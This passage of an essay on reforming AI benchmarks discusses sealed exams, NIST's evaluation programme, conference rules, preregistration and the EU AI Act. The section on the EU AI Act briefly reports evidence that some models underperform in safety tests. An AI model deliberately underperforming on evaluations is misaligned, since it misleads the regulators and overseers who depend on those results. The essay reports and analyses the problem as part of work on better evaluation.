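PeerBench relies on hashes, which are short codes that a computer calculates from documents. Changing one word of a document changes its hash, but in practice nobody can work out the document from the hash. In each round, which might last a month, examiners write private tests and publish only their hashes. They run the models, then publish hashes of the answers. A public source of random numbers selects some of the questions, which the examiners must reveal so that others can check them against the hashes and run them again. At the end of the round everything becomes public, and nobody uses those questions again.

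Several familiar tricks would become harder. Examiners can't swap questions after seeing the answers. Companies must sign up before the round and can't withdraw a bad result. A model released before the examiners wrote the questions can't have trained on them. Examiners also pay a deposit, which they lose if they cheat.

The design still has gaps. In the prototype, examiners send questions to a service that the AI company runs, so the company sees the questions during the exam and could, in principle, pass them to a stronger model than the one it entered. Examiners also gain influence when their ratings of other people's tests come close to the final consensus, which could discourage them from marking down a test for a flaw that everyone else missed. Cheng and colleagues leave the scoring system to future work.

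Single-use questions are also expensive. If a programming task costs $15,000, as Heiner estimates, a monthly round of 100 tasks would cost $1.5 million, or $18 million a year. Cheng and colleagues hope to reuse some questions eventually. They suggest funding the system through entry fees and public money, and having a neutral organisation such as NIST run it.

Benchmark developers have already adopted secret questions without the rest of the scheme. FrontierCode's latest version has private tasks, and OpenAI keeps most of GDPval private. In both cases, outsiders have to trust the organisation that holds the questions.

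### What secrecy hides

Keeping a test private gives models less chance to memorise its answers, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to find its mistakes. Outsiders could count the broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro because Scale AI had published 731 of the benchmark's tasks. If those tasks had been private, the mismatch between the description that specified one space and the test that required two might have gone unnoticed for years.

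The way questions are selected can do as much harm as a faulty question. Cheng and colleagues point out that the organisers of Humanity's Last Exam selected questions that five particular models had failed, which put those five at a disadvantage against later models. In an extreme case, models A and B could each solve half of all possible tasks, but a test made up only of tasks that A solves and B fails would give A 100% and B 0%. Readers can allow for this if they know how the organisers chose the questions, but with a secret test they know only what the organisers tell them.

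Cheng and colleagues propose letting researchers practise openly on retired questions and reserving new ones for official scores. They would also publish a summary of each secret test's topics and difficulty, and rotate examiners from several institutions. These safeguards would let outsiders eventually find mistakes, but perhaps a month or more after people had used the score to choose a product. Delayed publication also works better for questions that are cheap to replace, such as arithmetic problems, because few organisations could afford to replace a hundred expert-written software projects every month.

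### Government examiners

NIST announced a programme called AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) on 27 July 2026 (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). It tests models on data that NIST keeps private. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, anyone may enter a model that meets the technical requirements, and the programme will grow in four phases. NIST warned against reading too much into early results because it was starting with few datasets and tasks.

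As in DARPA's speech contests, the examiner in AITE has no model of its own in the competition. But DARPA's contests also decided who got research money, so laboratories had a strong reason to enter and accept the result. A company that expects to do badly in AITE can stay away. Federal purchasing might eventually provide a similar incentive. According to NIST, its AI centre has an agreement with the General Services Administration to support evaluation when the government buys AI.

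Publicly funded evaluators can still have conflicts of interest. In October the centre's partnership with Scale AI, which also sells training data to AI companies, produced its first benchmark, DualChem, to help government agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026; CAISSI is the centre's new abbreviation). The centre also has orders to work with leading American developers, and it has published assessments of several Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.3. There is no evidence that this has affected the results, but a Chinese company might reasonably prefer an evaluator outside the United States.

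### Conference rules and plans made in advance

Conferences can reject papers, which gives them more power over researchers than people who only write guidance. In 2019, NeurIPS tried a milder approach, encouraging researchers to release their code and giving them a reproducibility checklist. Joelle Pineau and colleagues, who ran the programme, reported that the share of accepted papers with code rose from just under half in 2018 to nearly three-quarters. Code sharing was probably growing anyway, so the programme may not have caused the whole increase. The share also includes any paper with available code, whether or not the code worked.

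NeurIPS later made a checklist compulsory. Researchers must state, among other things, whether their paper reports error bars, but they may answer "no" if they give a reason. Bean and colleagues found statistical comparisons in only 16% of benchmark papers from six conferences, including NeurIPS. Many of those papers came out while the checklist was in force, so it evidently wasn't enough to make such comparisons common.

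Since 2021 NeurIPS has also had a separate track for work on datasets and evaluation, and both Bean and colleagues and Reuel and colleagues submitted their papers to it. For the 2025 conference, anyone submitting a new dataset had to make the data available to reviewers and describe it in a standard machine-readable format. The organisers could reject a paper without review if it didn't meet these requirements. These rules help other people find and rerun a test, but a benchmark could satisfy all of them and still measure the wrong thing.

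Preregistration addresses selective reporting by having researchers record their plans before collecting data, as the psychology replication teams did. Registered reports go further, because the journal accepts a study based on its plan, whatever the result.

In 2021, Anne Scheel and two colleagues compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis was supported in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers. Less biased publishing is the natural explanation, although psychologists may also choose this format for ideas they think are less likely to work. It is harder to show that preregistration makes findings replicate. In 2023, John Protzko and colleagues reported a very high replication rate for studies that used preregistration along with other good practices, but the journal retracted their paper the next year, partly because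 they had not preregistered the analysis behind their main claim.

NeurIPS hosted workshops for preregistered machine-learning studies in 2020 and 2021. An initiative called Evals-consensus aims to build agreement on how to evaluate AI, and the *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) describes it as "functionally a pre-registered protocol". There are no figures for AI equivalent to the 44% and 96%.

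Preregistration is easier to evade in machine learning than in psychology. A machine-learning researcher can run a public benchmark overnight and then register a prediction that matches the result, whereas a psychologist would have to recruit volunteers first. Sealed exams would prevent this, since nobody could try the questions beforehand. Under PeerBench, examiners commit to their questions and companies commit to taking part, which in effect preregisters both.

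One proposal would change what researchers are rewarded for. *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* asks conferences to create a track for papers that show earlier work is wrong. A researcher who found 30 wrong answers in a little-known benchmark would have somewhere to publish them. Reviewers would still have to decide which corrections matter, and if they accepted only critiques of famous papers, most benchmarks would remain as unchecked as they are now.

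### Benchmarks in European law

The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce serious risks from general-purpose models with "systemic risk", among other extra duties. Under Article 51, these are models with high-impact capabilities, which officials may judge with the help of benchmarks. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, so a company can't escape the duties just by making its model score low on benchmarks. Officials can also add a model below that threshold to the group, using benchmarks among other criteria.

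This reverses the incentive companies have on leaderboards. A high score here can bring extra work and supervision, so a company would gain from a low one. A model could also do worse than it is able to without anyone at the company intending it. The *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* notes that the International AI Safety Report cites evidence of some models starting to underperform in safety tests. A benchmark may therefore fail to rank models fairly when someone wants a low score, even if it works when everyone is trying for a high one.

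Using a test in law therefore raises the stakes immediately, but it improves validity only if the law also sets standards for the test. The EU has begun to set such standards through a voluntary Code of Practice, which companies can use to show that they comply with the Act. The International Network notes that one of the code's appendices requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A company that signs the code and reports one score from one run of a saturated test should therefore have trouble meeting that requirement. How much trouble depends on whether the officials who read the evaluation have the expertise and data to challenge it.

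Lawmakers also work slowly, so a law that named SWE-Bench Pro when OpenAI recommended it would have held companies to a test that was discredited within months. Article 51 avoids this by referring to benchmarks in general and letting the European Commission update the details, but the Commission must still make the difficult choice of which tests to trust.

### The call for an evaluation science

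*Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, by Weidinger and colleagues, makes the broadest proposal. It draws three lessons from fields such as aerospace, transport and medicine: tests should reflect performance in real use, researchers should keep refining them as they learn more, and the field needs institutions and shared norms to support this work.

NIST has started to act on the first lesson. In August it published TEVV-Athlon, a framework for assessing the real-world effects of AI systems, which it intends to be adaptable to many kinds of application (NIST, 2026). In November its AI centre released *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (NIST, 2026) for comment until February 2027 ("SI" is the agency's abbreviation for super intelligence). An uplift study measures how much better people do a task with AI than without it, for instance with only an internet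 search. It measures AI's practical effect more directly than a benchmark does, but it requires human volunteers, so it is slower and more expensive than running a program overnight.

People are also building institutions for AI evaluation. The members of the International Network, who used to call themselves AI safety institutes, changed the name when they turned to the science of measurement. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes their meeting in Seoul, held alongside a machine-learning conference, where they compared tools and discussed the problems of testing agents. Students can now learn the basics from a textbook. One chapter, Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, starts from Cronbach and Meehl and lists the ways an inference from test items to an ability can fail.

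The Princeton University researchers point out that aircraft systems must meet reliability targets before they enter service, with stricter targets where a failure would do more harm. Aircraft makers refine their tests partly because a regulator can keep a plane on the ground, whereas most of the AI evaluators described here can only publish a report.

### Advice and incentives

A simple way to sort the reforms is to ask what a researcher or company would lose by ignoring each one.

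| Reform | What someone who ignores it would lose |
|---|---|
| Checklists for benchmark makers | Nothing, except perhaps some reputation |
| Government guidance on tests and statistics | Nothing |
| Publishing item-level data | Nothing |
| NIST's blind tests | An official result, which few customers yet ask for |
| Sealed exams | A certificate, if buyers come to expect one |
| Registered reports | A promise of publication whatever the result |
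| Conference rules on data | The chance to publish there |
| The EU's Code of Practice | A straightforward way to show compliance with the law |

The first three rows are advice. Advice can help because some bad benchmarks come from ignorance, and Reuel and colleagues believe that most do. A team that has never heard of a canary string may add one once someone explains it. But advice won't persuade a company to publish a score that makes its model look worse, or a student to spend a year validating a test when creating two new ones would produce two papers.

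The other reforms offer a reward or threaten to withhold one, but the incentive is still weak where nobody asks for the result. The strongest incentive in academic publishing is the threat of rejection, which applies mainly to data and documentation because an organiser can check them in minutes. An expert needs much longer to judge validity. Arena's "preliminary" label for privately tested models shows that a small rule can work without an expert's judgement. The label makes a lucky score less useful in an announcement, and nobody has to prove that the company did anything wrong.

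Recommendations can become incentives when someone with money or authority adopts them. Without any new research, NeurIPS could require Bean and colleagues' checklist for every new benchmark, and federal buyers could insist on item-level results before signing a contract. Funding maintenance is harder, since someone has to correct a popular benchmark's answers, watch for contamination and announce when it should be retired. Reuel and colleagues include retirement as a stage in a benchmark's life but have no criteria for it, because they scored only benchmarks still in use.
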